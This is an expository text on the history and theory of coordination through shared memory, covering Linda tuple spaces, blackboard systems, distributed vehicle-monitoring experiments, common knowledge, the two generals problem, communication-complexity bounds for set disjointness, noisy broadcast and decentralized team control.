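In 1985 David Gelernter of Yale University published *Generative Communication in Linda*, which approached shared storage from the field of parallel programming instead of artificial intelligence. Linda is a small set of operations that a programmer adds to an existing language. Programs communicate through a tuple space, a shared store of short ordered lists called tuples. For example, the tuple ("job", 17, "north") might represent a delivery job.

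Linda has three basic operations:

- **out** writes a tuple to the store.
- **read**, later shortened to **rd**, copies a matching tuple and leaves the original there.
- **in** copies a matching tuple and removes it.

A program finds a tuple by giving a pattern in which some fields have fixed values and others specify only a type. The pattern ("job", any whole number, "north") matches every northern job. If several tuples match, Linda returns any one of them. If none matches, the program waits until another program writes one that does. The program therefore does not have to poll, and it does not miss a tuple written just before its request, because a request can match tuples already in the store as well as new ones.

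Linda has no scheduler, levels or credibility ratings. Each program's code determines what it writes and requests, and Linda does not rank the possible contributions. A designer who wants urgent jobs done first has to encode their urgency in the tuples and the patterns.

The choice between **read** and **in** also determines whether a post is a broadcast or a message to one agent. If agents only **read** the tuple recording that the north bridge is closed, it stays available to everyone. If an agent removes a tuple with **in**, only that agent receives it, although the writer did not have to name a recipient. Removing the bridge tuple by mistake would hide the closure from every agent that had not yet read it.

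Removal is useful for sharing out work. Suppose the store holds ("job", 17, "north") and ("job", 18, "north"), and two truck agents, A and B, are looking for northern jobs. If reading a job and deleting it were separate steps, B could read job 17 after A had read it but before A deleted it, and both would drive to the same customer.

The **in** operation finds and removes a tuple atomically, so no other operation can come between the two steps. If the store handles A's request first and gives it job 17, that tuple is gone when the store handles B's request, so B receives job 18. A third agent would wait until someone posted another northern job. The agents divide the work without a scheduler or any knowledge of one another. Processes in the Hubble pipeline achieve the same result by changing a letter in a file name to claim an observation.

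The same operation can protect information that changes. To reserve one of three free trucks, an agent removes ("free trucks", 3) and writes ("free trucks", 2). Any other agent that needs the number has to wait until the new tuple is written. In effect, this locks one tuple briefly, whereas a knowledge source in the parallel Hearsay-II locked whole regions for its entire run.

Atomic removal does not protect against failure. If A takes job 17 and then crashes, the job is no longer in the store and no agent is doing it. A could write ("in progress", 17, "A") after claiming the job, but it might crash between the two operations. Some later tuple-space systems added transactions, which restore a removed tuple if the agent fails before finishing. Reading every matching tuple is also awkward in basic Linda, because repeated reads with the same pattern may return the same tuple. For an agent to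 read all the road reports, the reports need serial numbers so that it can request each in turn.

### Why few people used blackboards

Blackboard systems were still rare outside research laboratories at the end of the 1980s. One reason was that people had to write the knowledge by hand. HASP's specialists spent a great deal of time explaining their methods to programmers, work that Nii and colleagues call frustrating. In speech recognition, the leading systems of the 1980s used statistical models with probabilities estimated from recordings, so more data could partly replace more experts.

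Blackboard systems were also "deceptively difficult to implement", according to Corkill, Gallagher and Johnson, who note that most teams had started from scratch. Corkill's remedy was GBB, a skeletal system from 1986. He explains in *GBB* that the programmer describes the structure of the blackboard and the tool generates a database suited to it, so that programs can find and add entries quickly.

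Corkill reports two further reasons that Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers, suggested in 1989: blackboards are worth the trouble only for complex problems, and a team that has used one to understand its problem can often rebuild the program without it. HARPY was an earlier example of how fast a specialised program could be.

Corkill accepted that this sometimes happened, but argued that other problems would always need a program that could change its approach while running, and that large programs would remain easier to maintain if their parts were independent. He attributed the slow adoption mainly to a lack of commercial tools and experienced developers, and to a "myth" that blackboard programs were too slow. He expected several applications to enter service within a year. Corkill worked for a company that specialised in blackboard software, so he had an interest in this explanation.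 He was right that some problems suited the design. The mission control system for Canada's RADARSAT-1 satellite, launched in 1995, used GBB for planning. But better tools could not remove the need to write the knowledge by hand, and they did not help where a specialised program already worked well.

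## Blackboards spread over several machines, 1979 to 1991

A network of microphones that tracks vehicles over a large area collects data in many places. Every sensor could send its raw readings to one central computer, but Durfee warns in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, a 1999 textbook chapter, that this could involve a huge amount of unnecessary communication. The network would also stop working if the central computer failed. In *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, Corkill and Lesser (1984) rule out a global controller because they want performance to decline gradually when part of the network breaks down.

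Victor Lesser, one of the designers of Hearsay-II, and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts studied networks in which each computer, or node, had its own blackboard, knowledge sources and scheduler. On a single shared blackboard, recording a hypothesis also broadcasts it, but a node with its own blackboard can record a hypothesis for its own use and decide separately whether to send it, when, and to which other nodes. The receiving node must then decide how much weight to give the message and whether to change its own work because of it.

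Nodes still have to prepare and absorb messages when the network is faster. Lesser (1991) notes in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* that this work can be considerable if the messages are large or the nodes are of different kinds.

### Tentative results that correct each other

Around 1980, designers usually divided a problem so that each node had all the data it needed for its own part, and the nodes exchanged little except their finished answers. This works when the parts are independent, but tracked vehicles cross from one sensor's area into the next, and a strange reading in one area may make sense only alongside readings from another.

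In 1981 Lesser and Daniel Corkill proposed what they called the functionally accurate, cooperative approach. Each node works out what it can from incomplete data, sends tentative, high-level results to other nodes, and continues without waiting for replies. The receiving node compares these results with its own, which may complete a partial answer, expose a contradiction or leave fewer possibilities to examine. The network is "functionally accurate" if it arrives at an acceptable answer even though some of the messages are wrong.

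Lesser illustrates the approach with two nodes, A and B, that track aircraft by sound in overlapping areas. Node A's sensor picks up an aircraft at times 1 to 3 and misses it at times 4 and 5. From time 4 to time 7, the sensor also picks up reflections of the aircraft's sound, which look like a second aircraft, called a ghost. Node B's sensor picks up the real aircraft at times 5 to 10.

Without any messages, A would join all its readings into one long ghost track and so dismiss the real aircraft. It would not be sure of this, because it could not find the source of the reflections or tell whether the track continued into B's area. B would have part of the right track but too few readings to be confident of it. Placing the two nodes' maps side by side would not help, since A's map is wrong, and neither node has a complete answer that could simply replace the other's. They have to revise their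 answers together:

1. B sends A its tentative track for times 5 to 10.
2. A finds that this track would connect with its own readings from times 1 to 3 if its sensor had missed the aircraft at times 4 and 5. It removes those readings from the ghost and adds them to the aircraft's track.
3. A still has to explain its readings from times 4 to 7. Those from times 5 to 7 come from the area that both nodes cover, and information from B helps confirm that they are reflections. The aircraft's completed track also gives A the source of the reflections.

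B's message was useful before B could be confident in it. If both nodes had waited until they were sure, neither would have sent anything, because each needed the other's data to become sure. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, acting early on doubtful segments and syllables had misdirected the search. B's message was safer to act on because it combined several readings into one track and because A had its own data to check it against.

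Nodes of this kind are harder to build than stand-alone systems and do more computing. They have to keep rival explanations, record what information each conclusion relied on, and reconsider a conclusion when that information changes. In 1994 Carver and Lesser wrote in *A First Step Toward the Formal Analysis of Solution Quality* that nobody had formally analysed how good the approach's answers were or what conditions it needed to succeed.

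### Three copies of Hearsay-II

In the first test, Lesser and Erman (1980, *Distributed Interpretation*) connected three nodes, each a complete Hearsay-II system, and gave each one a continuous part of the same spoken sentence. The parts overlapped so that at least one node received each word in full, because Hearsay-II's word verifier could not distinguish missing sound from sound that did not match, and would have treated half a word as a bad match.

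The nodes sent each other high-level results, such as phrase hypotheses, but no sound data. With limited traffic, they reached the same result as a single Hearsay-II system that had the whole sentence. Lesser describes the gain in speed from using three nodes as slight.

The researchers also tested the network with a faulty communication channel, and it continued to work well when messages were lost. One reason is that no node relied on hearing from another. Each node treated an incoming hypothesis exactly like one of its own, so a lost message left it with one fewer hypothesis to work with.

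The same simple rule caused trouble even when messages arrived. Nodes often sent results that were irrelevant or too late to be useful, and sometimes repeated work another node had already done. Corkill and Lesser describe nodes that found a good solution for their part of the sentence and then, with no way to switch to a more useful problem, kept producing worse alternatives.

The nodes also distracted one another. A node with noisy data could not find the right answer alone, but it had few firm constraints to satisfy, so it often produced a wrong answer quickly. It sent this answer to nodes with better data, which then tried to extend the wrong phrase instead of developing their own correct ones. The least reliable messages therefore tended to arrive early, when the other nodes had few results to compare them with.

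Even a correct message can distract the nodes that receive it. Durfee describes nodes that share so many results that they all start combining the same ones in the same way. They then search one part of the problem several times and leave the rest unexplored.

Lesser uses a small example to show that the order in which nodes do their work also matters. Node 1 has two promising tasks, rated 95 and 90. Node 2 has one promising task, rated 95, and two doubtful ones, rated 50 and 40. Each node starts with its highest-rated task, as a scheduler on a single machine would. When node 2 finishes, it has only the doubtful tasks left. It runs the one rated 50 next, but of these two, only the one rated 40 contributes to the final solution.

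Node 1 could have prevented this mistake by first doing its task rated 90, with very little loss to its own work. The result would have changed the ratings of node 2's doubtful tasks from 50 and 40 to 40 and 60. No rule for sending messages could have helped at that point, because node 1 had not yet produced the result that node 2 needed.

### The vehicle monitoring testbed

Further experiments would have required major changes to Hearsay-II, so the Massachusetts group built a simulator, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed. Each simulated node was a blackboard system that received sounds from its own sensors and helped identify and track vehicles moving across a flat area. Researchers could change the accuracy, range and position of the sensors, the knowledge sources at each node, and the rules for communication.

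The testbed first separated how credible a result was from how important it was to work on it, which Hearsay-II's ratings had combined. When a node in the speech network received a phrase with a high rating, it treated the phrase as credible and gave priority to extending it. Nodes in the testbed also had a second blackboard for goals, which described results they might produce next. A node could rate a neighbour's track as credible but give a low rating to the goal of extending it, so it could use the information without dropping its own work.

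The right balance depends on which node has better data. A node that gives priority to incoming information is easily distracted. If it gives priority to its own data, it may ignore the message that would have corrected it, as node A would have done if it had kept its long ghost track.

Nodes could also send goals to one another as requests. A node with an incomplete track might send its neighbour a request to look for a vehicle near their shared border, and the neighbour could send only results that answered such requests. Those results were more likely to be relevant and to arrive when needed.

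The researchers then gave each node a role, which specified the kinds of results it should concentrate on, the nodes it should exchange information with, and how far to trust each of them. A fixed rule to distrust a certain node worked well when there was a lasting reason for it, such as an error-prone sensor. But the relative quality of the nodes' data often changed unpredictably.

Fixed roles had a similar weakness when two nodes could do the same job. Giving one of them priority prevented duplication but could delay an important result if that node was busy or had poor data. Lesser did not consider duplication wasteful if the second node would otherwise be idle, or if the first answer was so doubtful that the network would probably need an alternative.

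One set of experiments compared a hierarchy, in which nodes sent their results to a higher-level node that combined them, with an arrangement in which nodes cooperated as equals. Neither was clearly preferable, though the researchers had expected the hierarchy to do better. Lesser explains that the higher-level node could not make full use of the results it received because it lacked the knowledge to combine some of them. For example, its knowledge sources could not join a track covering times 3 to 5 to one covering times 6 to 10, even if speed, position and vehicle type all matched, because the two tracks had no moment in common.

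### Everything, only finished work, or an early sample

Even when a node can identify which others need a result, it must also determine when to send it. *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, 1987) studied nodes that each have access to only part of a task and have limited communication. The group's rules for sending partial results ranged from sending all of them to sending only those that were locally complete, meaning that the node could do nothing more with them alone. An intermediate rule was to send a small first piece early and the finished result later.

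A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. Node B processes ten readings, one per step. In the first three steps it starts a real track and then two false ones. In the next two it adds one reading to each false track, then abandons both. It spends the last five steps completing the real track.

| Rule | Messages sent to A | Messages about false tracks | When A first hears of the real track |
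|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 10 | 4 | Step 1 |
| Send only what is locally complete | 1 | 0 | Step 10 |
| Send the first piece and the finished result | 4 | 2 | Step 1 |

Suppose A takes one minute to read a message and wastes five minutes on each false track reported to it, while early news of the real track saves it 15 minutes. Compared with sending only the finished track, sending everything adds nine minutes of reading and ten minutes of wasted work, so A loses four minutes overall. Sending first pieces adds three minutes of reading and the same ten minutes of wasted work, so A gains two minutes. If each false track wasted seven minutes instead of five, A would do better to receive only the finished track.

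Durfee gives similar advice without numbers. Sending everything is reasonable if extra messages do little harm in the receiver's memory and false leads are short. If a partial result is likely to make several nodes explore the same possibilities, the sender should finish its own work on it before sending it. Sending a partial track early is useful near a border, because the neighbour can then look for the other half. If the neighbour finds that no other half is possible, the first node can stop pursuing a false track.

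A node that withholds too many results can delay the whole network, or even prevent it from reaching a solution that depends on one of them.

Nodes can also send results only on request. Durfee recommends this when nodes produce many results and the others need only a few. When many possible results would be of interest but few turn up, it makes more sense for nodes to announce the ones they find. Requests also add a delay, because the question has to reach a node and the answer has to travel back.

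Nodes that do not expect a message cannot tell when it has gone missing. A sender can ask for an acknowledgement and repeat the message until one arrives, a method sometimes called murmuring. This makes delivery more reliable but adds traffic.

### Sharing plans as well as results

To judge whether a result will be useful to another node, the sender needs some information about what that node will be doing when the result arrives. Edmund Durfee and Lesser developed partial global planning to provide this information. Each node sends the others its planned tasks, with their order and expected durations, and can use the plans it receives to decide what to do first and which results to send.

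The node first examines its data with a simplified version of its usual knowledge to get a rough picture of the tracks it is likely to find, without confirming them. It turns these possible tracks into goals, orders them, and estimates how long each will take and how good the result will be. It sends this summary to other nodes. A node that receives several summaries looks for goals that affect one another and combines them into a partial global plan, which covers only the parts of the nodes' work that interact.

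Suppose node A has two tracks to complete. One lies within its own area and will take 20 minutes, and the other reaches the border with node B and will take 10. A plans to do them in that order, so the border track will be ready after 30 minutes. B has 10 minutes of other work and then a faint track that continues across the border. The faint track will take B 30 minutes alone, or 15 with A's result.

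If A keeps to its original order, its result arrives after B has spent 20 minutes on the faint track. Once the nodes exchange plans, A can do the border track first. Its result is then ready just as B finishes its other work, so B completes the faint track after 25 minutes instead of about 40. A still finishes both its tracks in 30 minutes.

Durfee and Lesser's method scheduled the highest-rated plan first and fitted the others around it. It improved the order of work step by step without comparing every alternative, and did not try to find the best possible plan. Their paper *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers* describes nodes that agree on a consistent plan when they can and otherwise form their own from the information they have, which may be out of date.

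Lesser reports that partial global planning made the testbed's nodes work together much more coherently. It also required them to exchange plans as well as results. With 13 nodes, it was no longer practical for every node to exchange plans with every other. A single round would have taken 13 × 12 = 156 private messages, so the researchers had higher-level nodes compute the plans for the others.

The method also relied on nodes being able to estimate how long their work would take and following their plans most of the time. If their tasks had little to do with one another, the planning could take more work than it saved. In vehicle monitoring, poor coordination usually only delayed the answer, so the experiments provide less guidance for tasks in which a badly coordinated action is hard to undo.

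### How closely to follow events

A node's plan is useful to other nodes only if the node mostly keeps to it. Hearsay-II's scheduler re-evaluated its next action after every change to the blackboard. This helped a single system use new evidence, but in a network it would make each node's next action hard for the others to predict.

Durfee and Lesser studied this conflict in 1988 as a trade-off between predictability and responsiveness. They varied how far a node could depart from its plan before it had to notify the others. Suppose node A planned to send B its border track in 10 minutes but now expects to need 12. If A must report any change of more than one minute, it sends a revised plan, and B may rearrange its work. If the tolerance is three minutes, A sends nothing and B keeps to a plan that is slightly wrong.

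*Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) reports that frequent revisions kept plans closer to the nodes' current situation but required extra messages and computing, so accepting a less accurate plan could be better. In one case, the more predictable nodes did better even when the researchers ignored the extra messages and computing. The responsive nodes had changed their plans every cycle and repeatedly gone back over work they had already done.

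In this case, communicating less would have been better even if messages had taken no time to write, send and read, because each accurate update caused other nodes to abandon useful work. Most reasons for staying silent concern that time, and later formal models of communication assign a penalty to each message.

Lesser and Corkill also report that simple coordination methods do well when nodes have very little or very much work, or when their behaviour varies greatly. More elaborate methods are worthwhile mainly when nodes have a moderate amount of work, and only if the nodes are predictable enough for plans to remain useful.

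### Delays that improve the result

By 2014 Lesser and Corkill had collected several experimental results that existing theory did not explain. Some suggested that agents need to communicate less than the structure of their tasks implies. Hala Mostafa, for example, had studied a class of problems where exchanging information looked useful, but found it very hard to construct one where the best strategy required any communication. In other experiments, simple plans that covered only the main interactions worked well, as did methods that changed the amount of coordination as the agents worked.

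In 1979 Richard Brooks and Lesser studied traffic lights that adjusted their signals in response to neighbouring lights. Because all the lights could change at once, each was responding to settings its neighbours were about to replace. Performance improved when the lights made smaller changes, gave priority to information from certain neighbours, or updated less often.

Cesar Fernandez and colleagues found a similar effect in 2003 with agents that had to choose mutually compatible values. Deliberately delaying some messages could produce solutions faster, make the system more robust and reduce traffic.

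For example, suppose two delivery truck agents must use different loading bays, but both have chosen bay 1. They read each other's posts, see the conflict and switch to bay 2 at the same moment. They then see a new conflict and both switch back. The agents could continue like this forever, even though each post is correct when written and every message arrives intact.

Now suppose each agent has a one-in-two chance of waiting instead of switching in each round. The conflict ends when exactly one switches, which has a probability of one in two (2 × ½ × ½), so they need two rounds on average to settle on different bays.

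Lesser and Corkill suggest that something similar happens in larger networks. Agents that repeatedly improve a tentative solution often find small parts of the right answer early. If a group of neighbouring agents has time to make its choices consistent, it produces a correct fragment that can guide the rest of the search. Constant updates interrupt these groups before they reach agreement. Slower updates let more fragments form, so the network may finish sooner even though each agent responds later to new information.

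The benefit depends on the method the agents use. *Asynchronous Execution of Max-sum Belief Propagation* reports that delayed or lost messages made little difference to a method called damped Max-sum, and contrasts this with recent findings that message delays greatly improve some distributed searches. In damped Max-sum, an agent combines each newly calculated message with its previous one, so its messages change gradually. Delays may have added little benefit because damping already limits the sudden changes that cause agents to switch back and forth.

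Lesser and Corkill offered their explanation as an intuition and knew of no formal theory that accounted for these effects in detail. Such a theory would have to predict how the frequency of incorrect or outdated information, and the kind of errors it contains, affect the work of the whole network. They thought this would be difficult because an agent that receives a mistake may base new results on it and send them to others. The theory would therefore need a statistical model of the entire search, including all the unfinished answers that the agents exchange.

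## What theory says about a noise-free shared store, 1979 to 2015

The theory that Lesser and Corkill wanted would have had to cover wrong messages, late messages and a whole search. Meanwhile, researchers in distributed computing, communication complexity and control theory had studied a simpler case, in which agents share a record and every reader sees exactly what the writer wrote. Some of the results they could prove for this case are about what agents can do with a public record but not with private messages. Others give the number of bits the agents must write, with and without noise, or a way to plan for the whole team.

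### Knowing that the others know

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use a puzzle to show that a public announcement can be useful even if everybody already knows what it says. Some children have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them all together that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and the children answer at the same time.

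Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both answer no the first time, because each sees mud on the other. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes. He answered no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time.

Before their father spoke, Alice and Bob each knew that someone was muddy. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it, since for all she could tell he saw only clean foreheads. She learned this from the announcement. If the father had secretly told each child the same thing, none of them could have worked out anything new.

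The announcement made the fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses place common knowledge at the top of a scale and distributed knowledge at the bottom. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know could work the fact out. For example, if one delivery agent knows that the north bridge is closed and another knows which truck needs it, the two have distributed knowledge that the truck's route is blocked. The levels in between are facts that one agent knows, facts that all know, facts that all know that all know, and so on.

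In a network of computers with separate memories, all these levels differ. For processors that share one memory and draw their knowledge from its contents, the levels are identical, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. This is a strong argument for a blackboard, but it applies only to findings that agents have already posted.

### The two generals

Private messages cannot produce the same result if any of them might go missing. Jim Gray described the standard illustration in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither attacks unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

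General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn." A cannot rely on the plan until he knows the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows A will not attack without it. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, which puts him in the position B was just in.

Yemini and Cohen published a detailed proof in 1979 that no exchange of messages can solve the problem. Halpern and Moses give a short version. Suppose a plan works after some number of delivered messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack whether or not he received it, so the plan would work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, and B would then have to attack without having heard of the attack.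 The generals fail even when every messenger gets through, because they must allow for the possibility that one did not.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one level of knowing that the other side knows. They prove that if messages can fail to arrive, or if they always arrive but the delay has no upper limit, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. The time, for example, can be common knowledge without messages if everyone can see the same clock.

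Agents that can accept a small risk of failing to coordinate have an easy solution. Tamir, Livshits and Shadmi (2021), in *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication*, describe a plan in which the first general sends several messengers and attacks without waiting for a reply, and the second attacks if at least one messenger arrives. If the enemy has a one in ten chance of capturing each messenger, independently of the others, three messengers make a joint attack 99.9% likely. More messengers raise that probability, but it never reaches 100%.

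### Readers who look at different times

Halpern and Moses show that the members of a group must all acquire common knowledge at the same moment. Agents that check a blackboard at different times do not learn of a post together, so guaranteed delivery is not enough to make the post common knowledge.

Their example has two processors and a link that always delivers, either at once or after a fixed delay, say one minute. The sender has to wait a minute to be sure the message has arrived. The receiver can't tell whether the message was fast or slow, so it has to wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. Because the message may have been slow, the sender can't be sure that the receiver has reached this point until two minutes after sending. Each further level of certainty takes another minute, so the processors never complete the infinite series.

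A link that always took exactly a minute would solve the problem, because both processors would know when the message arrived. A shared clock also solves it if the message includes the time it was sent. Suppose a post reporting the bridge closure is stamped 9:00, all the agents use the same clock, and it is common knowledge that each one checks the board at least once a minute. At 9:01 the closure is common knowledge, even though the agents read the post at different moments.

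Real clocks disagree slightly, and agents take varying amounts of time to absorb what they read. Strictly speaking, practical systems therefore never gain common knowledge of anything new. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state that such systems can reach, ε-common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact within an interval of known length ε, everyone learns within such an interval that this is so, and so on. This is enough to coordinate actions that must happen within ε of each other. A board that every agent checks each minute can coordinate trucks that have to leave within a minute of one another, but not two agents that must act at the same instant. During the interval, some agents have read the post and others have not, so their actions may conflict. Distributed databases briefly have the same weakness whenever sites record a transaction at slightly different times.

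### How many bits the agents must write

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits agents must exchange to answer a question when each has only part of the data. In its shared-blackboard model, all agents can read the board, and its contents determine who writes next. A method is measured by the number of bits the agents write in the worst case, and reading is not counted.

The standard test problem is set disjointness. Each of k agents holds a subset of the same n items, and they have to find out whether any item belongs to all the subsets. For example, 100 depots each stock some of 1,000 parts, and their agents have to find out whether any part is stocked at every depot.

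*On Information Complexity in the Broadcast Model* (Braverman and Oshman, 2015) describes a simple method. The agents take turns writing on the board. Each lists the parts its depot lacks, except those already listed, and an agent with nothing to add writes a single bit to say so. After the last turn, any part not listed on the board is at every depot.

Suppose there are three depots and four parts. The first depot lacks parts 1 and 3, so its agent posts both. The second lacks parts 3 and 4, but its agent posts only 4 because 3 is already on the board. The third lacks parts 1 and 2, and its agent posts only 2 for the same reason. All four parts are now on the board, so no part is in stock at every depot. The agents established this with four entries, although the depots had six shortages in total.

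Naming one of 1,000 parts takes about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Each part appears on the board at most once, so the agents write at most about 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits, plus up to 100 bits from agents with nothing to add. In general, for n parts and k agents, the agents write on the order of n log n + k bits.

With private messages, every agent could send one coordinating agent a yes or no for each part, which would take 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 bits. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) proves that any method using private messages needs at least on the order of nk bits, where n is the number of parts and k is the number of agents, when k is at least of the order of log n.

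To see why, suppose the coordinator asks the depots about one part at a time and stops when it finds a depot that lacks it. The results would fit in a short list with one depot's name beside each part. But if most depots have the part, the coordinator may have to send many separate messages. The agents can reduce what the coordinator has to learn from them only by learning more from the coordinator. Braverman and colleagues show that the sum of the two amounts is always of order nk in the worst case. They extend the bound to agents that must divide n tasks among themselves when not every agent can do every task, a common job for a blackboard.

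The simple blackboard method is close to the best possible. Braverman and Oshman prove that the best method needs on the order of n log k + k bits. The log k factor arises because, for each part that some depot lacks, the record has to identify one such depot among k, which takes log k bits. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) derives the n log k term in a different way. Doubling the number of depots roughly doubles the number of bits needed with private messages, but adds only about one bit per part on a blackboard. These results leave out constant factors, so the tenfold saving in the example is approximate.

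To reach the lower bound when there are many parts, agents have to hold some findings back. With a million parts and 100 depots, naming a part takes about 20 bits. Braverman and Oshman have each agent post only when it can list at least a hundredth of the parts not yet on the board, and otherwise pass. An agent that posts describes its whole batch as one set, which takes only about 8 bits per part. If no part is in stock everywhere, at least one agent always has a large enough batch, so the agents cannot get stuck. The agents switch to naming parts one by one when fewer than k², or 10,000, remain, so with only 1,000 parts they would never use batches.

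### What noise adds

If a store is noise-free, n agents each holding one bit can make all the bits public in n posts. In 1984 Abbas El Gamal asked how many broadcasts they would need if the broadcasts were noisy. In this model, agents broadcast one bit at a time, and each listener independently hears the wrong bit with a fixed probability below one half. One agent, the receiver, has to work out everyone's bit.

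The obvious remedy is for each agent to repeat its bit and for the receiver to go with the majority. But the receiver has to get all n bits right, so the number of repetitions must grow with log n, for a total of the order of n log n. Gallager (1985), in *Finding Parity in a Broadcast Network*, found a cheaper method. When an agent broadcasts a bit, the listeners together hold many independent copies of it and could identify it almost with certainty if they combined them. They would have to broadcast to do so, and Gallager's method keeps this to one extra bit each:

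1. Each agent broadcasts its own bit a few times.
2. Each agent belongs to several small groups, arranged so that no two agents are together in more than one, and is responsible for one of its groups. It estimates the bits of that group's other members from what it has heard.
3. It then broadcasts one more bit, which tells the receiver whether the group has an odd or even number of 1s.
4. The receiver uses the groups to check each agent's bit. If a group consists of A, B and C, its number of 1s is odd, and B and C both seem to have a 1, then A should have a 1 as well. The receiver makes this calculation for every group that includes A, adds what it heard from A directly, and takes a majority vote.

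Group size grows with log n, and the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of group size, so the total number of broadcasts is of order n log log n. Suppose 40 million agents use a channel that flips one bit in ten, and accept a 1% chance that the receiver makes any mistake. Gallager's formulas give 44 broadcasts per agent for plain repetition and 16 for the group method, compared with one without noise. His proof requires more than 30 million agents at these error rates, so the formulas do not establish a saving for small teams.

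Gallager conjectured that no method could do better. Goyal, Kindler and Saks (2006), in *Lower Bounds for the Noisy Broadcast Problem*, proved this, up to a constant factor, for agents that speak in an order fixed in advance and cannot stay silent on their turn. *Algorithms for Noisy Broadcast under Erasures* (2018) reports that Efremenko, Kol and Saxena later showed that the bound does not hold if agents can decide who speaks next as they go along.

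How many extra broadcasts noise requires also depends on what the receiver needs to know. Goyal and colleagues give a method for counting the agents that have a 1, without learning which ones they are, in a number of broadcasts proportional to n. The method relies on errors being independent and occurring at exactly the same rate for every listener, which they consider unrealistic. Noise also requires fewer extra broadcasts if listeners can tell that a bit is missing than if they mistake a wrong bit for a right one.

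In these models, noise has only a modest effect on the number of broadcasts but a much greater effect on common knowledge. Even a small chance of losing a message prevents the two generals from reaching common knowledge, however often they repeat their messages.

### Planning for a team that shares a memory

A team also has to decide how its agents should act on what they read. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, study teams whose agents each have some private data and all see one shared memory. They show that a designer can plan for such a team as if it had a single decision-maker who sees only the shared memory. They call this the common-information approach.

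Their simplest example can be restated in terms of deliveries. The blackboard shows whether the bridge is open or closed. Each of two truck agents reads the blackboard, knows whether its own street is busy, and chooses between two routes. A rule for one agent names a route for each of the four combinations of bridge and street, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. A designer who wants the best pair of rules has to compare 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

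A hypothetical coordinator sees the board but neither street. The coordinator cannot choose the routes directly, but can give each agent a prescription, such as "take the tunnel if your street is busy and the other road if it is not." For each board entry, each agent has 2^2 = 4 possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The designer finds the best pair separately for an open bridge and a closed one, which takes 32 comparisons instead of 256.

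No agent has to act as the coordinator. All the agents see the same board and know the same plan, so each can look up the prescription that the coordinator would have given it. Each can also look up the others' prescriptions, so it knows how another agent will respond to a post, except for the effect of that agent's private data. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of individual rules corresponds to a coordinator's plan with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the best coordinator's plan does as well as the best set of individual rules.

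The same method works when agents act many times and keep adding to the board. The coordinator then holds a belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of the state of the world and the agents' private data, given what is on the board. Each new set of posts updates the belief. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the agents can act optimally using only this belief and their own private data, without the full history of posts. The designer can find the plan by working backwards from the last step, with methods that already existed for single decision-makers.

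An older approach improves one agent's rule at a time while keeping the others fixed, and it can stop at a poor solution. If two trucks plan to meet at the worse of two depots, neither gains by going to the better one alone. The imaginary coordinator can change both prescriptions at once.

Posting also makes planning easier. Suppose two agents each have three private yes-or-no observations and two possible actions. A prescription specifies an action for each of the eight combinations of observations, so each agent has 2^8 = 256 possible prescriptions and the pair has 65,536. If each agent posts two of its three observations, the board has 16 possible contents, each with only 16 pairs of prescriptions to compare, for 256 comparisons in all. Posting also gives the agents more information to act on. If they keep a lot of data private, the belief becomes very large. Ten agents with three private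 yes-or-no observations each have about a billion combinations between them.

The approach has an important limit for the question of when to post. Nayyar and colleagues assume that agents choose what to send to the shared memory by a "pre-specified protocol". The agents might share everything after a fixed delay, share everything at regular intervals, share only their actions, or share nothing. A designer can solve the problem under each of these rules and compare the results, but the method does not let an agent consider whether a particular observation is worth posting. (Earlier work on Dec-POMDPs, a standard model of teams with partial information, had already made sending a message one of the agent's choices.)

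### Free reading, honest writers and fixed turns

The bit counts for set disjointness depend on assumptions that working systems may not meet. The most important is that reading takes no work. If all 100 depot agents read the whole 10,000-bit board, they read about a million bits in total. If they send their lists to a coordinator instead, they write 100,000 bits, and the coordinator reads each bit once. The coordinator is therefore better in this example if reading a bit takes as much work as writing one. Reading took little work for the programs these theorists had in mind, but it is a large part of the work for language models.

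The method also assumes that every writer is honest and correct. If the first agent wrongly lists a part as missing from its depot, later agents won't list it again, because it is already on the board. Agents that have the part see no contradiction, since another depot might lack it. The rule against repeating entries saves bits by removing confirmations, but a reader might otherwise have suspected an entry that no other agent confirmed. Gallager's method adds confirmations back, but they protect only against transmission errors, because an agent with a false belief repeats the same mistake each time.

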